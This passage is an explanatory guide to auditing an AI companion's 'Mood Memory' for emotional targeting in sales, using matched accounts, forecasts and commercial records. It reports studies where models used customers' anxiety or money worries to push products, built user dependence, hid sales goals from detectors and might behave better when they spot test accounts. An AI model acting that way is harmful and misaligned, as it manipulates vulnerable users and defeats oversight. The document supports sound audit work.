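Juniper's makers promise never to use Mood Memory to decide when to make offers, but Ruth can't check this herself. An auditor can find out what the system stores, test what it can predict, compare how it treats matched accounts, examine what its makers reward, and look for patterns in its commercial records.

### Establish what the system stores and infers

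The auditor starts with internal documents: database layouts, deletion schedules, maps of which systems send data to which others, and the list of inputs to the software that chooses ads, prices and notifications. If any input on that list is derived from conversations, whatever it is called, the company has broken its promise to keep conversation data out of that software. These documents describe how engineers meant the system to work, so the auditor also needs records from the live product.

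Outsiders can get some of these records through data-access requests. The exports that participants gave Dash and colleagues showed each time ChatGPT had used its note-saving tool, so the researchers could trace every note to the message that prompted it. Test accounts make this easier because the auditor knows all the information entered into them. If an invented user's data comes back with a "resilience score", the company must have inferred it. Exports can still be incomplete, and ChatGPT's may now omit saved notes.

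A profile that the assistant rebuilds on demand won't appear in any export, so the auditor has to get the assistant to produce it. *MemAudit* (2026), a test of AI memory, uses synthetic users with known characteristics and measures how much of that information the memory reveals after a series of conversations. For an emotional version, a test user could mention, over six weeks, several times they got upset after being criticized, and the auditor could then ask Juniper what upsets this person. Asking again with Mood Memory off would test the promise that Juniper then stops searching old chats for patterns. A poor answer wouldn't prove that the information was gone, because *MemAudit* warns that a low score may not reveal whether the fault lay in saving the information, retrieving it or judging the answer.

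Profiles stored as numbers need a different test. The auditor can ask consenting users to rate their moods, then check whether a simple model can estimate those ratings from the numbers the company holds. If it can, the company has emotional information, whether or not anyone labelled it as such.

### Test predictions on later data

If the company says it can forecast moods, the auditor can freeze the model on 30 June and have it forecast July to September for users who agree to rate their feelings. The forecasts must beat the person-mean baseline and each user's recent average, and must also track changes within individual users. The auditor should withhold the ratings from the developers until all the forecasts are in, because developers who see them may pick whichever version of the model happens to fit.

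The auditor should also select the most predictable users from one period and measure their predictability in a later one, for example by selecting them from the July forecasts and measuring them in August and September. Using the same scores for both steps would make some people look predictable through luck alone.

Auditors should apply the same test to commercial scores. A company might truthfully say it doesn't forecast moods while calculating each user's "likelihood of upgrading today". If a user's score tends to rise on days when that user reports feeling low, the score depends on mood or on something that changes with mood.

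Poor forecasts don't clear a system, since exploitation doesn't require them.

### Compare accounts that differ only in emotional history

In the third step, the auditor creates pairs of accounts for the same invented person, with the same location, type of device and starting date. Both users discuss the same report and manager in messages of similar length, but one is upset by each setback and the other takes it calmly. After six weeks, both ask for a template, ask about the paid plan and say goodbye, in identical words. The auditor compares the tone of the replies, the offers, the notifications and any attempt to stop the user leaving. The auditor then repeats the test with memory off. Any difference that persists would suggest that some part of the system still uses the old conversations.

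No published audit appears to have done exactly this, but several have tested parts of it. The closest is by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, who tested whether customer-service assistants exploit what customers reveal. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended by itself, then told it to promote the other one. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, saying for example that the customer was too anxious to think straight or was calm. The researchers counted a reply as exploitative if it used that sentence as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, and measured targeting like this:

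targeting = (rate with sales goal − rate without it, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for other customers)

Across 619,600 replies, 14 of the 15 models promoted the option they had been told to sell, and 12 used distress or money worries to do it. In the nine open models, the sales goal raised the rate of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For customers short of money, the difference was 10.4 points. In the newest Gemini model in the study, these differences were 19.4 and 21.6 points. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so a developer can evidently prevent most of this behavior.

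Jiang and colleagues put the distress in the current message. An audit of long-term profiling would put it in a conversation from weeks earlier, where a model might ignore it.

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether remembering a user affects how well a model understands emotions. The researchers gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as what Kevin most likely feels when he gets an unexpected promotion. The questions are about other people, so the user's circumstances shouldn't affect the answers. The researchers then added a profile of the user to the model's instructions. Each of the 30 profiles had an advantaged version, with wealth and useful connections, and a disadvantaged one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

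| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Scores changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, most of the drop came from having any profile, and the user's status made a smaller difference. An auditor who compared an upset user with a blank account would confuse the effect of having a profile with the effect of what it says, so both accounts need a history. The study shows that memory can distort how a model interprets emotions. It doesn't show that an emotional history does so in today's assistants, because the profiles described social position rather than past feelings and the models are now old.

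Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran matched accounts live on X. The experiment, designed for 1,120 accounts, had AI agents play 14 kinds of user. Agents of the same kind followed the same instructions, but some of their accounts displayed a different age, gender or location. On average, these details hardly changed what X recommended, but they did change recommendations for particular kinds of user, in different directions. Roughly twice as many of these effects were statistically significant as chance would produce, so about half of the significant ones could be flukes. Even so, an auditor who reported only the average could miss a system that pushes offers at some unhappy users but not others.

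An auditor who can't run enough real accounts might build a copy of the assistant instead. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), testing a copy may be meaningless unless the auditor knows the underlying model and its standing instructions. An audit of emotional profiling would also need the product's real memory software. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems went along with users' misconceptions more than models given the earlier conversations directly. The step that extracts notes caused much of the increase. A copy with old chats pasted in could therefore behave better than the product.

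### Work out how many conversations to run

Suppose that accounts with a calm history receive an upgrade offer in 5% of conversations, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 6% for accounts with an upset history. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it exists. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is:

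n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With 0.05 and 0.06, this gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,150 conversations per group. At three minutes each, the 16,300 conversations would take a person more than 800 hours, so in practice AI agents would have to run most of them. Detecting larger effects takes far fewer conversations, about 2,200 per group for a rise from 5% to 7% and about 430 for a rise from 5% to 10%.

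The formula assumes that every conversation is independent, but conversations from one account tend to resemble each other. With 20 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the auditor must multiply the total by 1 + (19 × 0.05), or 1.95, which gives about 15,900 conversations per group, spread over nearly 800 accounts. Testing four outcomes instead of one also makes a false alarm more likely. Tightening the significance threshold to 1.25% for each outcome corrects for this, but raises the number of conversations needed per group, before the adjustment for correlation, from 8,150 to about 11,600.

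A one-point rise in the average can also hide a much larger rise for some users. If nine users in ten still get offers 5% of the time and the tenth gets them 15% of the time, the average is 6%. An auditor who knew in advance which kind of user to test would need only about 140 conversations per group to detect the jump from 5% to 15%. Testing ten well-chosen types of user may therefore reveal more than testing a very large sample of average ones.

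An audit that finds no difference may have missed a small one. If both groups of 8,150 received offers exactly 5% of the time, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points either way. An undetected rise of half a point would mean 50,000 extra offers a week across ten million weekly conversations.

### Score the replies

Offers are easy to count, but tone and replies to goodbyes need a scoring scheme. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, separates replies that deepen attachment from those that maintain boundaries. Attachment-deepening replies include those that flatter the user, present the chatbot as better than human company or try to prolong the conversation. Boundary-maintaining replies include those that suggest talking to another person. An auditor could use these categories to score replies to goodbyes like those De Freitas and colleagues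 collected.

Current models do badly on tests of this kind. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in simulated conversations of up to six turns. Across 12 measures of dependence-building behaviour, the models avoided the behaviour in only 35.0% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 59.7%. The models avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3% of the relevant conversations, and avoided inviting the user to come back or keep talking in 1.7%. When a simulated user who felt unheard by their sister put pressure on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model called itself a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

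These figures don't show how often ordinary users get such replies, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. Reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 70.9% of the conversations they checked. Some of the failures may be mild, since an invitation to keep talking can be ordinary politeness. The scoring is fairly reliable. In 83.3% of the cases that outside experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the automated judge. But the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test, and Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. That doesn't prove bias, but an auditor should use models that aren't being assessed.

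A count of manipulative phrases doesn't measure their effect either. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, when the researchers told the model to use cues such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies contained them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. More frequent use of these cues was not consistently associated with more success in changing people's beliefs or behaviour. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so an audit in one market may not apply to another.

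### Tell care from exploitation

If Juniper is gentler with the upset account, that difference is not a fault. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini treated customers who were short of money differently, but in their favour. It advised one not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell. An audit that counted every difference as misuse would have penalised the model for this.

*ConMem* (2026) compares replies with and without a particular memory and labels the change as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The risky category covers memories that are unsupported, overgeneralised or invasive. It doesn't specifically cover commercial use, so an accurate and relevant memory of Ruth's fear of failure might pass as useful even in a sales pitch. The auditor should also ask who gains from the change. Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down which differences will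 count against the company, such as more offers, higher prices or pressure to stay.

This distinction is difficult to detect automatically. The best detector that Jiang and colleagues trained classified 83% of sales replies correctly. Its mistakes were concentrated in replies to vulnerable customers, possibly because comforting and exploiting someone involve many of the same words. A human should therefore read a sample of the replies to upset accounts, including replies that the detector passed.

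### Guard against unrealistic tests

Test accounts may be recognisable because they have no purchase history, write at regular intervals or repeat the same phrases. An advertising system might classify them as bots and show them no ads, and a capable model might detect an artificial conversation and behave better than usual. Auditors can check for this by comparing how often test accounts and similar real users see upgrade offers. If real users see them in 5% of conversations and test accounts in 1%, the test isn't measuring the product that people use. Auditors can also take conversations donated by real users, change only the emotional passages and see whether the results match those from scripted conversations.

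Small choices in an audit script can also hide misconduct. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up a study in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their instructions gently favoured it. The most effective short user prompt it tested cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold in ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A test user who happened to ask for a comparison table could therefore make a biased assistant look impartial. Simulated users can also make an assistant look more manipulative than it is with real users. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues found more manipulative cues in synthetic conversations than in real ones. Auditors should vary their scripts and publish the exact wording.

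### Examine what the makers reward

Auditors can find exploitation by comparing matched accounts and still not know what caused it. When Jiang and colleagues told models to hide their sales goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals could barely tell whether a push came from the company's instructions (AUC 0.53 to 0.61). Two human reviewers were right 56% and 66% of the time. Auditors therefore need to see the instructions, along with the data and scores used in training.

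Instructions can work like a reward even without retraining. In the same study, telling the open models that they would earn 100 points for a sale and should consider the customer's wants and fears raised their targeting of anxious customers from 6.7 to 11.6 points.

The auditor should also ask how the company decides which version to release. Suppose it trains ten versions purely for users' benefit, and the share of users who return the next day varies between versions with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the company always releases the version with the highest return rate, that rate will be about 1.5 points above the average version's each time. After several rounds, the company may have selected for clingy behavior without training for it. The auditor could find evidence of this in the minutes of release meetings and the results of product experiments, but not in a description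 of the training process.

Even if the goals set for a system are harmless, it can learn to exploit susceptible users from approval ratings alone. The auditor can check for this by running the matched accounts on versions saved before and after each stage of training. If the gap between upset and calm accounts appears after one stage, that stage is the likely cause.

### Check commercial records against mood

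The final step uses records of real offers, prices, notifications and purchases. If the company stores mood estimates, the auditor can compare them directly with these outcomes. Otherwise the auditor has to estimate moods from messages, and errors in those estimates will hide much of the effect.

In the earlier example of a million users, the detector flagged 330,000 people, of whom 60,000 were really in a low mood, and missed another 40,000 who were. Suppose the company shows upgrade offers to 10% of users in a low mood and 5% of everyone else. An auditor comparing flagged users with the rest would see rates of 5.9% and 5.3%, so the doubled rate would look like an increase of about a tenth.

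Other causes can produce the same pattern. Ruth may write more on bad days, reach the limit of her free plan and trigger an automatic upgrade offer. The auditor can compare each user's low days with their ordinary days, at the same hour and after similar amounts of use, but can't rule out every alternative. An experiment is more convincing, and the company could run one by withholding all conversation data from its offer system for a random 5% of users for a month. If unhappy users in that group then received fewer offers than other unhappy users, the system had been using their conversations.

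Log audits also put users' privacy at risk. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21.31% of the 179,057 conversations they examined, and rated 3.62% as posing a high or extreme privacy risk. Those users had donated their histories, but an auditor inside a company might process the messages of people who never agreed. The auditor would also have to estimate the moods of users who had turned off mood estimation, which would create the profiles the audit was meant to prevent.

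Zaman and Hoque reduced the risk by removing names automatically and analysing the conversations with a model they ran themselves. An auditor could also run the analysis on the company's computers, export only totals for large groups and delete the mood estimates afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, shows what such summaries can look like by describing clusters of vulnerable users, including isolated people who called the AI their "only outlet". An auditor could compare offers across clusters like these without reading each person's messages, but would then find it harder to notice when the software had put someone in the wrong cluster.

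### Decide who should carry out the audit

The steps need very different kinds of access.

| Step | Access needed | Possible without the company's help? |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Data maps, database layouts, complete records for test accounts | Partly, through data requests and donations |
| Predictions | A frozen model or its past forecasts, and users' own ratings | Rarely |
| Matched accounts | Many ordinary accounts | Yes |
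| Rewards | Instructions, training scores, release decisions | No |
| Commercial records | Offers, purchases and messages, in a secure setting | Only for users who donate data |

A company can carry out every step itself before release, when problems are easiest to fix. Self-assessment can be serious work. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, most of them from Google DeepMind, tested Google's own model and published their methods along with unflattering results. But a company chooses which questions to ask and when to stop, and it has little reason to look hard for faults that make it money.

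Outside researchers have no such conflict, but they usually see only what a customer sees. They may also face legal risk because running test accounts can break a platform's terms of service. Morosini and colleagues relied on a 2018 American court decision and worked with a law clinic before collecting data from X.

An independent auditor with inside access can combine the two, provided the contract allows the auditor to see raw records, choose the test dates and publish the findings. Payment is the weak point, because an auditor that the company selects and pays could lose a client by writing a critical report. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fees from the industry.

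One model is California's SB 1119, a law on children's use of chatbots. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The bill's late-August text defined a child safety audit as an independent third party's assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" needed to comply. An earlier version made the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, which gives auditors a strong reason to be truthful. But an audit of controls can still miss misuse. A company could have a written ban on emotional targeting and a committee to enforce it while its offer system learned to target users' emotions anyway. The auditor should have to run matched accounts as well as read the policies.

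Regulators need the power to demand documents, inspect live systems without warning and punish false answers. They rarely have the staff to run thousands of test conversations, so they would probably do best to set the tests, check a sample of auditors' work and investigate when results conflict. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. A regulator that held this register could check the source of a suspicious sales pitch instead of guessing from the wording.
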